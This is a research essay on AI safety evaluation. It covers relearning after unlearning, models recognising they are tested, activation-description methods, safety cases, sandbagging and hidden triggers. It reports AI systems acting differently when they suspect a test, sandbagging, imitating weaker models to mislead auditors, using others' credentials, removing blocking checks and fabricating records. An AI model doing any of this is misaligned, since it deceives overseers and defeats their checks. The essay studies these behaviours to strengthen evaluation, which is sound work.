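A relearning test, like the Welsh one, needs a control model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues came close to providing one by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

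The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their general abilities did not suffer. They resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not improve their knowledge of the filtered subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking in a model of the same design. Wikipedia can hardly have taught that model much about biological threats, so the circuit-broken model must have kept knowledge that the filtered models never had.

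Filtering prevents a model from storing facts, but the model can still use them if they are in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. An auditor who gives a model search tools would therefore need to test the whole system, because filtering may offer little protection when the model can look facts up.

Later studies agree that many unlearned models recover quickly, but they also show that recovery depends heavily on how the model is retrained. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a case in which unlearning cut accuracy from 78.9% to zero and retraining restored it to 78.2%. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining on text in the same format as the forgotten material restored more than retraining on text about the same topic. According to *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a model can resist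 one kind of retraining but recover most of the forgotten content under another. A failed attempt at relearning therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was erased, and neither does a probe that finds nothing.

Resistance to relearning can also be a sign of damage. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), some models recovered little because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour. If a model fails to relearn hazardous facts, an auditor should therefore check whether it can still learn harmless ones at a normal pace.

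Real removal may still be possible. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small networks on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on data without some of its rules. The networks soon stopped using those rules but could still relearn most of them much faster than a new network could. They lost that advantage only after much longer fine-tuning. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), one unlearned model stayed close, throughout an attempt at relearning, to a model that had never been trained on the data.

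Researchers can usually afford that comparison only when the model learned the facts in fine-tuning, because they can then train a second copy without them. Deeb and Roger found facts learned this way the hardest to recover. For knowledge from a model's original training, a developer who had trained a copy without it could release that copy instead.

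## Unspoken recognition of being tested

The models in the previous experiments hid a fact or a skill. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and not say so. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. It is a problem because developers use tests to predict how a model will act in ordinary use, and a model may act differently when it recognises a test. IAPS points out that evaluations inform deployment decisions under the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

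Suppose an evaluator leaves someone else's password where a coding agent will find it, and the agent doesn't use it. The agent may have written in its reasoning that the password looked like a trap, recognised the trap without mentioning it, or believed the password was real and chosen not to use it. An evaluator can count how often the model mentions a test, check whether its behaviour changes when the cues that suggest a test are changed, or read its activations. These methods can give different results, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and then behave as it would have anyway.

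### What models say about tests

The easiest measurement is to count how often a model says it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged its evaluators about being tested, or refused to answer, about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier Claude models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

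A model that says it is being tested may be wrong. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test checked whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a long task, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones.

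All six models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen attribute this to the models often misjudging what the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the second case, they presumably mistook a genuine warning for a planted one.

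Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Stating that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it substantially. This is better evidence than the correlation, which may arise because models that guess the objective correctly are also better at the task. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real cases, and six models is a small sample. Still, an evaluator who knows only that a model recognised a test can't assume that its score is too high.

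### One added line

A black-box evaluator can also test for recognition by changing the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such a test on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into cheating. The only change was a line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

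The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.1 may have ignored the line, or it may have already recognised the honeypot and cheated anyway. We can't tell which from the cheating rates. Fable 5.2's drop shows that its behaviour depended on a line that did not change the task, so its 34% rate is a poor guide to what it would do in an environment it believed was a test.

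However, the line both identifies the environment as a benchmark and describes what it measures. Given Hsu and Arnesen's result, mentioning behaviour may have mattered more than mentioning a benchmark. An evaluator could separate the two effects by comparing a line that only mentions a benchmark with one that describes the benchmark as measuring something harmless, such as running time.

peralice calls the work "very tentative", since it took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison. The post originally described Fable 5.2 as "Very, Very Paranoid", a title that peralice withdrew after a reader's comment. The other observations in the post point both ways. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on an unfinished set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody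 had designed as a honeypot. If that pattern holds for more tasks, a low cheating rate on honeypots could mostly reflect how easily a model recognises them.

### Turning an activation into text

If a model's recognition that it is being tested doesn't appear in its text and isn't affected by the evaluator's cues, researchers can't find it by counting mentions of being tested or adding a line to the prompt. For such cases, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to describe activations in ordinary language. Unlike a linear probe, it doesn't require researchers to decide beforehand which property to look for.

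A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives one activation h from the model under study and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. If z leaves out what h contained, the reconstruction will be poor, so training the pair to reconstruct activations should make the descriptions informative. The training reduces the average of

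‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation and the formula adds up the squared differences between the two lists of numbers.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. A fresh copy writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because its training never included such an input. The researchers therefore first train both models on a simpler task. They cut off a text at a random point and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would need to consider to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

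In the main stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions. The reconstructor learns to reduce its error on them, while reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. A penalty discourages unreadable text. Anthropic calls the early descriptions "not insightful" and reports that descriptions become more informative as the reconstructions improve.

The researchers measure progress by comparing the reconstruction error with the error from always outputting the average activation. Suppose the activation h is (0.6, 0.8), its reconstruction is (0.5, 0.7) and the average activation is (0.2, 0.6). The squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for the reconstruction and 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 for the average. If these errors were typical, the share of variance explained would be 1 − 0.02/0.20 = 0.9. The real systems reached about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage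 and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

### Errors in the descriptions

Because the training rewards only reconstruction, the two models could develop a private code that looks like English but means something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

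The descriptions are often false, though. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about the general topic of a text were correct about 64% of the time, but claims about specific details, such as quotations and numbers, were correct only 24% of the time. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for recurring themes. These error rates cover only claims about the input text, which a researcher can check, so they don't measure how often the method is right about what a model has recognised.

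The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might also infer from an activation about a staged-looking scenario that the scenario is a test, even if the model under study had not done so. A linear probe is much less able to make such inferences. The verbalizer could also miss something the model has recognised, because some information in the activations may have no form that a model can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when researchers can find it by examining the activations in other ways. A description that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised one.

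### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. The evaluation checks whether the model will blackmail him. In one run, the model declined and gave no sign in its reasoning that it suspected a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

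To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used seven evaluations of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and nine of capability. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had a language model judge whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

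Awareness read from the model's internals exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail evaluation, where it was higher than the internal reading. The internal reading was lower partly because it covered only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long. But even tokens right next to the model's statement about a test had descriptions that did not mention one, so the method also missed recognition that the model had stated.

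The 5% threshold is also close to the rate in ordinary use. The method flagged two of 50 conversations from Anthropic's internal use of its programming tool, Claude Code, both about designing evaluations. With only 50 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Taking 50 tokens per transcript also magnifies rare errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be counted as aware by mistake. A rate just above 5% on an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the model recognized it was being tested.

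Some of the flagged descriptions may not express a belief about being in a test. On GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, the judge counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness. A model can recognise the style of a benchmark question without concluding that someone is testing it, because people also ask chatbots for help with exam questions.

### Checking the readings

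No one can directly observe whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings changed when that recognition should have changed. They compared evaluations with ordinary use, and also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, they turned a chemistry problem with options labelled A to D into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The readings were equal or lower after rewriting for all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

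They also steered the model with vectors taken from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that did not. On all six evaluations in this experiment, steering towards the testing prompt raised the readings and steering away lowered them. This is the least convincing of the checks because the researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may have been describing the added vectors.

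A different experiment tested whether the content of a description matters to the model's behavior. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description that mentioned the reward and changed "reward" to "penalty". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then steered the model along the difference between the two. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, which supports the claim that the description captured something the model uses. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

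Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that a black-box follow-up, such as asking the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation, might also track recognition. They prefer the internal readings because a model may work out the answer only when asked, and may not answer honestly. Both objections are reasonable, but the first also applies to a verbalizer that can make its own inferences. Running both methods on the same transcripts would show how much the internal readings add.

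Another audit provides some evidence of such a gain. Language-model auditors investigated a variant of the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective from the study by Marks and colleagues. According to The Decoder, auditors with the descriptions but no training data identified the root cause of the model's behaviour in 12% of runs, while those that relied on conversation or sparse autoencoders almost never did. The choice of layer mattered a lot, as descriptions from a later layer included some of the model's odd preferences but not the objective behind them.

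### Suppressing the recognition

Anthropic tested whether recognising a test changes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves, according to Transformer's article on the model's system card. Internal features related to "fake or suspicious content" and to AI safety grew stronger during training and responded to emails designed to lead the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed such features by steering, the model mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

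The suppressed model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition accounted for only part of the improvement. Anthropic suspects that the model pays more attention to its ethical principles when it recognises a test, and is not trying to fool the evaluator, but could not rule out that recognition had lowered the model's rate of deception in tests.

The steering may have removed more than the recognition of tests. A feature for suspicious content could also make a model wary of a real fraudster, in which case suppressing it would make the model less careful in general. Applying the same steering during ordinary work would help to separate the two effects. If the model behaved worse there too, the increase in misbehaviour during tests would not be a good estimate of how much better it had behaved because it recognised them.

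OpenAI and Apollo Research instead changed the model's written reasoning. The Decoder reports that removing the model's remarks about being in a test led to more covert actions, and adding such remarks led to fewer. This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that stating that the agent is in an evaluation makes no significant difference. The results may differ because the purpose of a test of covert behaviour is fairly obvious, so a model that recognises the test also knows what the evaluator wants. In the test about warnings, the models often guessed the purpose wrongly.

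The system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, criticised in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), gives more recent figures. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Scores were 6 or more in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

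cheema objects that the card hardly says how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. This is a fair complaint. If awareness shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts, a reader needs to know whether the model would have chosen better or worse without it, and a judge's opinion that the two were connected can't settle that. Suppressing the awareness and repeating the audit would give an estimate.

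A developer could also try to make recognition harmless. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. A model with this property could recognise every test without making the results misleading. To confirm that a model has it, an evaluator would have to vary the cues, as peralice did, over many tasks.

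### What the developers conclude

Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would make behavioural tests weaker evidence of alignment. The company also warns that a model might use this recognition to sandbag. It is building more realistic tests from records of its staff's work, but intends to keep lines of argument that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use.

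OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, likewise describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. According to Infobae, OpenAI accepts that a test can overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use if the model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI still uses fixed tests to compare models and to notice when a new one is worse. More realistic tests may only help for a while, because an environment that seems real to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. A model can recognize even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results.

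OpenAI's audits use agents with a large computing budget to search for failures. The audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up records without telling the user. Such behaviour is informative even if the model suspected a test, since it misbehaved anyway. An audit that finds no misbehaviour is harder to interpret, as is a clean result on a fixed test, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

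Monitoring real use largely avoids the problem of artificial scenarios, but models can adapt to monitoring too. Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that its models may understand its oversight better than its researchers think, which would make Anthropic less confident that the models can't exploit gaps in the monitoring.

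## From failing a test to lacking a capability

Developers often argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. Their evidence is usually a set of tests that the model failed. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call this inability argument the simplest and best understood way to argue that a system won't do something. They add that developers were largely relying on it at the time, sometimes without saying so.

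A safety case makes such an argument explicit. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the objectives a safe system must meet, the argument that it meets them, the evidence, and the scope within which the case holds.

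Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a language model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They break this claim into risk models, each with an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In one, the language model helps a technical non-expert attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Nobody can test that directly, so the evaluator uses hacking exercises instead and must justify the substitution. The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

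Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, set out most of the assumptions behind such an argument. With sampling and later changes added, it has five premises:

1. The tasks cover the capability.
2. The evaluators' elicitation came close to the best available.
3. The evaluators took enough samples.
4. The model cooperated.
5. Later tools or training will not change the result.

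### Tasks that cover the capability

Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest ways a model could help an attacker. A model that can't bring a non-expert up to the level of an apprentice is unlikely to be much help with more sophisticated attacks. This keeps the testing manageable, but it assumes that whatever is hard for people is also hard for the model. A model might write good attack code and still fail to navigate a simple website. The approach also works only for known kinds of attack, so their template relies on monitoring after release for new kinds.

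How many tests a model has to fail before an evaluator can conclude that it lacks a capability depends on how the required skills combine. Jo and Wilson describe models from educational testing that link each question to the skills it requires. In some, a correct answer requires every skill, as 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, while in others any one skill is enough. If an attack requires both finding a weakness and exploiting it, a language model that can't do one can't carry out the attack alone, though an attacker might supply the missing skill. If either of two methods would produce a pathogen, the evaluator has to show that the model fails at both. This requires a complete list of methods, and Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed way to make sure a list is complete.

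A model may also fail a task because the task requires something besides the capability being tested. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. A child may misunderstand a question, and infants of six to nine months will look at an object someone names before they can talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether task demands also hide the abilities of language models by measuring each ability in two ways, one more demanding than the other.

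In one reasoning puzzle, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is the tempting answer. In the demanding version of the test, the model had to write $1.50, while in the other it only had to give $1.50 a higher average log-probability per token than $3. Hu and Frank also compared the two versions using patterns of digits.

To test language abilities, Hu and Frank either measured the probability a model gave to a word or sentence or asked the model about it. For example, they compared the probabilities of "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", or asked the model which was more grammatical. They also tested models on predicting the last word of a passage. The more demanding method gave lower scores for all four abilities, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.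 They used only one wording for each language question, so the wording may explain part of that gap.

This is a problem for inability arguments, which are otherwise most convincing for weak models. However, some demands are part of the capability that matters. An attacker needs a model that can write instructions, and one that can only pick the right instructions from a list is much less useful. An evaluator should keep such demands and remove those that real use wouldn't impose, such as an unusual answer format. Failing both the original test and this easier version is better evidence of inability than failing only the original. If a model passes the easier version, a slightly larger model may soon pass both.

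Testing people on the same exercises would help to justify choosing them. If experienced hackers pass and novices fail, the exercises probably measure something relevant to real attacks.

### Elicitation close to the best available

Balesni and colleagues say that elicitation should bring out nearly the best performance a model can give, or else evaluators need a reliable way to estimate that performance from a lower score. They recommend using the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), finding and fixing the model's mistakes over several rounds, and fine-tuning it on correct examples where possible. If the model still fails, most users are unlikely to do much better with the methods available at the time.

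It is hard to say how much effort is enough, because the best methods change quickly and results tend to improve with the resources spent. Fine-tuning can also hide an ability. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves hard physics problems better by running simulations than by deriving exact answers. If all the fine-tuning examples show derivations, the model will try fewer simulations and score below its actual ability.

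Evaluators could make this premise more convincing by reporting the score after 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of work. A score that is still rising at 1,000 hours suggests they stopped too early. It is more reassuring if the score has levelled off, though they may have run out of ideas. A second team that chose its own methods could check for that.

### Enough samples

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, its success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Balesni and colleagues mention splitting the task into stages as a way to estimate lower rates. Suppose a model completes each of four stages in 10% of attempts. If the stages are independent, it will complete the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts at the whole task for a 95% chance of seeing a success, but a few hundred attempts at each stage would give a rough estimate.

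The stages may not be independent, however, because a model may build on an early mistake. A model might also find a shortcut that skips a stage. Evaluators can test for both by starting some attempts from the model's own earlier work and others from a correct solution to the previous stage.

The 3/n bound applies only to prompts like those tested, so evaluators should take some test prompts from real use. When every attempt fails, they should also report the highest success rate consistent with the failures, not zero.

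### A model that cooperates

Balesni and colleagues suggest three ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging: the model can't sandbag, monitoring would catch sandbagging, or the evaluators have prevented it.

A model that can't work out that a low score would benefit it has no reason to fail a test on purpose. This is a good argument that weak models aren't sandbagging, and evaluators can support it by testing whether the model can reason about deceiving its overseers. The argument becomes circular if the ability being evaluated is one the model would need for sandbagging, because evaluators would then be using the model's failure to prove that it couldn't have failed on purpose.

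Monitoring depends on where the model does its reasoning. If a model has to write out its plans in plain language, a person or another model can read them. Showing that monitoring works is much harder if the model can disguise its plans in innocent-looking text. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues considered it impossible to show this for a model that could plan entirely in its activations, although they hoped probes might eventually help.

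To prevent sandbagging, evaluators can fine-tune the model on correct answers to questions like those in the test. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore hidden abilities in password-locked models. The method assumes the model can't resist the training and the answers come from someone at least as capable as the model. It works best when the examples closely match the test, which is easy to arrange for multiple-choice questions. On a long task, the model soon has to continue from its own earlier steps, which differ from those in the examples. A capable model might notice the difference and start sandbagging again.

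Evaluators can also compare a model with others in the same series. If larger models usually do better, a sudden drop in scores is suspicious. But this works only if the models are otherwise alike and their abilities grow fairly smoothly with size. A model could also avoid suspicion by scoring about as well as expected.

The assumption that a model is cooperating is especially doubtful for the most capable models. In the audit that cheema criticised, from the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings often linked the model's choices to its awareness of being tested. That audit examined how the model behaved rather than what it could do, so it doesn't show how often the model sandbags. A safety case that relied on failed capability tests would be stronger if it reported the same kind of internal readings for those tests.

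### Changes after the test

A correct finding of inability can go out of date when customers connect the model to new tools or fine-tune it. If the model failed because of unlearning, retraining might also bring the knowledge back. The risk is lowest if the developer keeps the model on its own servers, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. Goemans and colleagues include such monitoring in their template, along with a procedure for revising the case when the threats change. They point out that nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so the developer has to anticipate more before release.

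Balesni and colleagues suggest using past improvements in elicitation to predict future ones. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it succeeds at a task half the time, and better scaffolding has typically doubled success rates within a year. A model that succeeds 30% of the time today is below the threshold but could reach 60% within a year. The developer could require a wider margin below the threshold or set a date for repeating the test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that stays in use from the start of development until the system is retired, and evidence of inability needs updating over the same period.

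### How much a failed test should change the estimate

An invented example shows how much depends on cooperation. Consider 2,000 models, half of which are capable of some dangerous task. Incapable models always fail the test, and capable ones that cooperate fail 10% of the time. A model picked at random therefore has a 50% chance of being capable before the test. By Bayes' rule, its chance after a failure is

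P(capable | fail) = cf / (cf + (1 − c)g),

where c is the chance before the test, f is the failure rate of capable models and g is the failure rate of incapable ones. Here c is 0.5, f is 0.1 and g is 1.

Now suppose that half of the capable models withhold their ability and always fail. The failure rate of capable models rises to f = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The evaluator could then try a probe for the hidden ability that wrongly flags 10% of the incapable models. The table shows how many models remain after removing those the probe flags.

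| Evidence | Capable models left | Incapable models left | Chance that the model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed test, all models cooperate | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Failed test, half of capable models withhold | 550 | 1,000 | 35% |
| Then a silent probe that misses a fifth of the 550 | 110 | 900 | 11% |
| Then a silent probe that misses four fifths of the 550 | 440 | 900 | 33% |

More tests of the same kind would hardly help. Over ten tests, almost all of the capable models that cooperate would pass at least once, but the 500 that withhold would fail every time. If a model failed all ten, the chance that it is capable would drop only from 35% to 33%.

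In the educational models that Jo and Wilson describe, a slip is a wrong answer from someone with the necessary skills, and a guess is a right answer from someone without them. Guessing makes a failure slightly less informative. If language models without the capability guessed correctly 25% of the time, the 9% in the first row would become 12%. Withholding is a bigger problem, because it affects the same models every time and doesn't average out as slips do.

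A probe adds more to a test when the two miss different models, so its overall detection rate isn't enough to predict how much it will add. Suppose three probes each catch 800 of the 1,000 capable models and wrongly flag 10% of the incapable ones. The first misses a fifth of the 550 capable models that failed the test and a fifth of the 450 that passed. If a model fails the test and this probe doesn't flag it, the chance that it is capable falls to 11%, as in the table. The second probe catches all 450 that passed but misses 200 that failed, so the same pair of results leaves an 18% chance. The third misses only models that passed, so a negative result after a failed test would rule out capability.

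An evaluator who wants to know how much a probe adds to a behavioural test should measure the probe's error rate on capable models that failed the test. In practice, these would have to be model organisms, meaning models trained to withhold a capability, and it is uncertain how well the result would carry over to models that withhold one without having been trained to.

### What behaviour alone cannot rule out

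No one knows how many capable models withhold abilities, and an estimate from tests would be useful. In the October preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't rule out a hidden ability unless the evaluator assumes that the model cooperates.

Mahran describes both a model and its evaluator by the inputs each can't tell apart. Inputs that an agent can't tell apart form a group, and the full set of groups is the agent's partition. An agent with a finer partition makes more distinctions. The agent must give the same reply to any two inputs in the same group, because nothing in its computation distinguishes them.

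In Mahran's worked example, each input is a solution to a problem. Its reasoning is either valid or flawed, and its final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible inputs. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it sorts the inputs into ten groups. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the evaluator sends a solution to a model, and the model passes if it returns a solution with the same final answer.

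One model reads both the reasoning and the answer, but always replies with valid reasoning and the correct digit. Another reads only the digit and gives exactly the same replies. Both pass, so the evaluator can't tell which one noticed the flawed reasoning. A third model misreads 8 as 3, so it has to give both digits the same reply and gets at least one of them wrong.

A model therefore can't reliably fake a distinction it doesn't make, so if it passes the echo test for every input, it makes at least the distinctions that the evaluator makes. But it can hide a distinction it does make, so if it fails, it might lack one of them or might have failed on purpose. The evaluator can conclude that the model lacks one only by assuming that it cooperated.

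The result for sandbagging follows from this. Suppose model B makes every distinction that a weaker model C makes. Then there is a way for B to reply so that

B's reply to s = C's reply to s, for every input s.

If a model that has a capability perfectly imitates one that lacks it, a test that uses only the replies can't tell them apart, however well the evaluator grades those replies. A better evaluator can catch an imperfect imitation, but then has to show that the difference comes from concealment rather than some other weakness.

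This proves that a perfect imitation is possible, but not that a real model could produce one or would try. B would have to know how C answers every question, including the ones C gets wrong. Cedar imitated a weaker model well enough to mislead auditors who read its transcripts, but only because the red team had trained it to. In the worked example, Mahran's result means failed tests can't establish what share of capable models withhold, but it gives no reason to think the share is as high as half.

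The theory also deals with distinctions between inputs, which are necessary for a capability but not sufficient. A program that copies its input tells every input apart but may be unable to do anything else. Mahran doesn't apply the result to fine-tuning or adding noise to the weights, because both change the model under test. These methods can therefore reveal abilities that no test of the original model's behaviour could.

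Probes have a similar limit. A model may distinguish between two activations that give the same probe reading, so a probe that detects nothing doesn't prove that an ability is absent. Mahran also shows that a new monitor lets evaluators make more distinctions only if it separates two inputs that the existing monitors confuse. Likewise, the probe in the invented example helps only if it catches models that the test missed.

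### Rare triggers and the bound for probes

Srivastava (2026) examines the premise about sampling in a February preprint, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. Srivastava considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on trigger inputs, which are rare in tests but common in real use. One example is a self-driving car whose developers hardly test it in snow before selling it to someone in a snowy region.

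Let ε be the share of test inputs that are triggers and δ the share in real use. L is how much more harm the model does on triggers than on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an evaluator draws m test inputs at random and uses the results to estimate the average harm in real use. For any method of estimation, the expected error in the worst case is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

For example, suppose triggers make up 0.1% of test inputs and half of real ones, and the unsafe model does the maximum harm on every trigger and none elsewhere. Its average harm in real use is 0.5, and the safe model's is 0. After 100 test inputs, the lower bound on the error is 0.125 × 0.999^100, or about 0.11. The error is this large because the test has a 90% chance of containing no triggers, and without triggers the two models behave identically. The evaluator would need about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance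 of seeing at least one trigger.

Srivastava's separate bound for evaluators who choose each prompt after seeing the earlier replies is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is only about 0.0002 with the same ε, L and m. The proof places the triggers at random, so on average they are as rare in real use as in the tests and do little harm. To make them rare in tests but common in use, Srivastava assumes that whoever deploys the model has a secret key for generating triggers, and that the evaluator can neither work out the key nor run the function that defines the triggers. A model could conceivably have triggers protected in this way, but this is much more specific than a general claim that black-box tests don't work.

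The preprint then gives a more encouraging result for white-box probing. It claims that an auditor can estimate the average harm to within e, with a chance of at most η of being further off, by using at least

m = (18 / γ²e²) ln(12/η)

inputs from real use and the same number of test inputs. Here γ is the share of triggers that the probe flags, plus the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. A probe that guesses at random has a γ of 0, and a perfect one has a γ of 1.

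This bound assumes that the auditor already has a probe that does better than chance. The auditor also has to know both of the probe's error rates to correct for them. The theorem doesn't cover the hard parts of a real audit, which are building such a probe and measuring its errors on triggers nobody has found.

The comparison with black-box testing is also unfair, because only the white-box auditor gets inputs from real use. If half of real inputs are triggers, a sample of ten will include at least one trigger 99.9% of the time. A black-box auditor given the same inputs could run the model on them and grade its replies. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses, 185 graded replies are enough to estimate the average harm to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. For the same guarantee with a probe that flags 80% of triggers and 10% of other inputs, Srivastava's formula gives a sample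 size of about 20,000 real inputs and 20,000 test inputs.

One step in the proof also seems to be wrong. It corrects the measured harm for the probe's mistakes, and the corrected figure is supposed to be right on average. But if half the inputs are triggers, each trigger does a harm of 1, and other inputs do none, the correction with the same probe gives about 1.12 for the harm per trigger instead of 1. The black-box bound for random sampling doesn't depend on this step, but the preprint doesn't establish that probes overcome the problem, and much of the advantage it gives them comes from seeing real inputs.

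### When failed tests are good enough

Both preprints show that certain kinds of model are possible, but not that they are common. Srivastava says the results don't imply that typical models have hidden triggers. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the risk to be acceptably low, but doesn't need proof that it is zero. On this view, behavioural tests with good elicitation can support an inability argument well enough for practical purposes.

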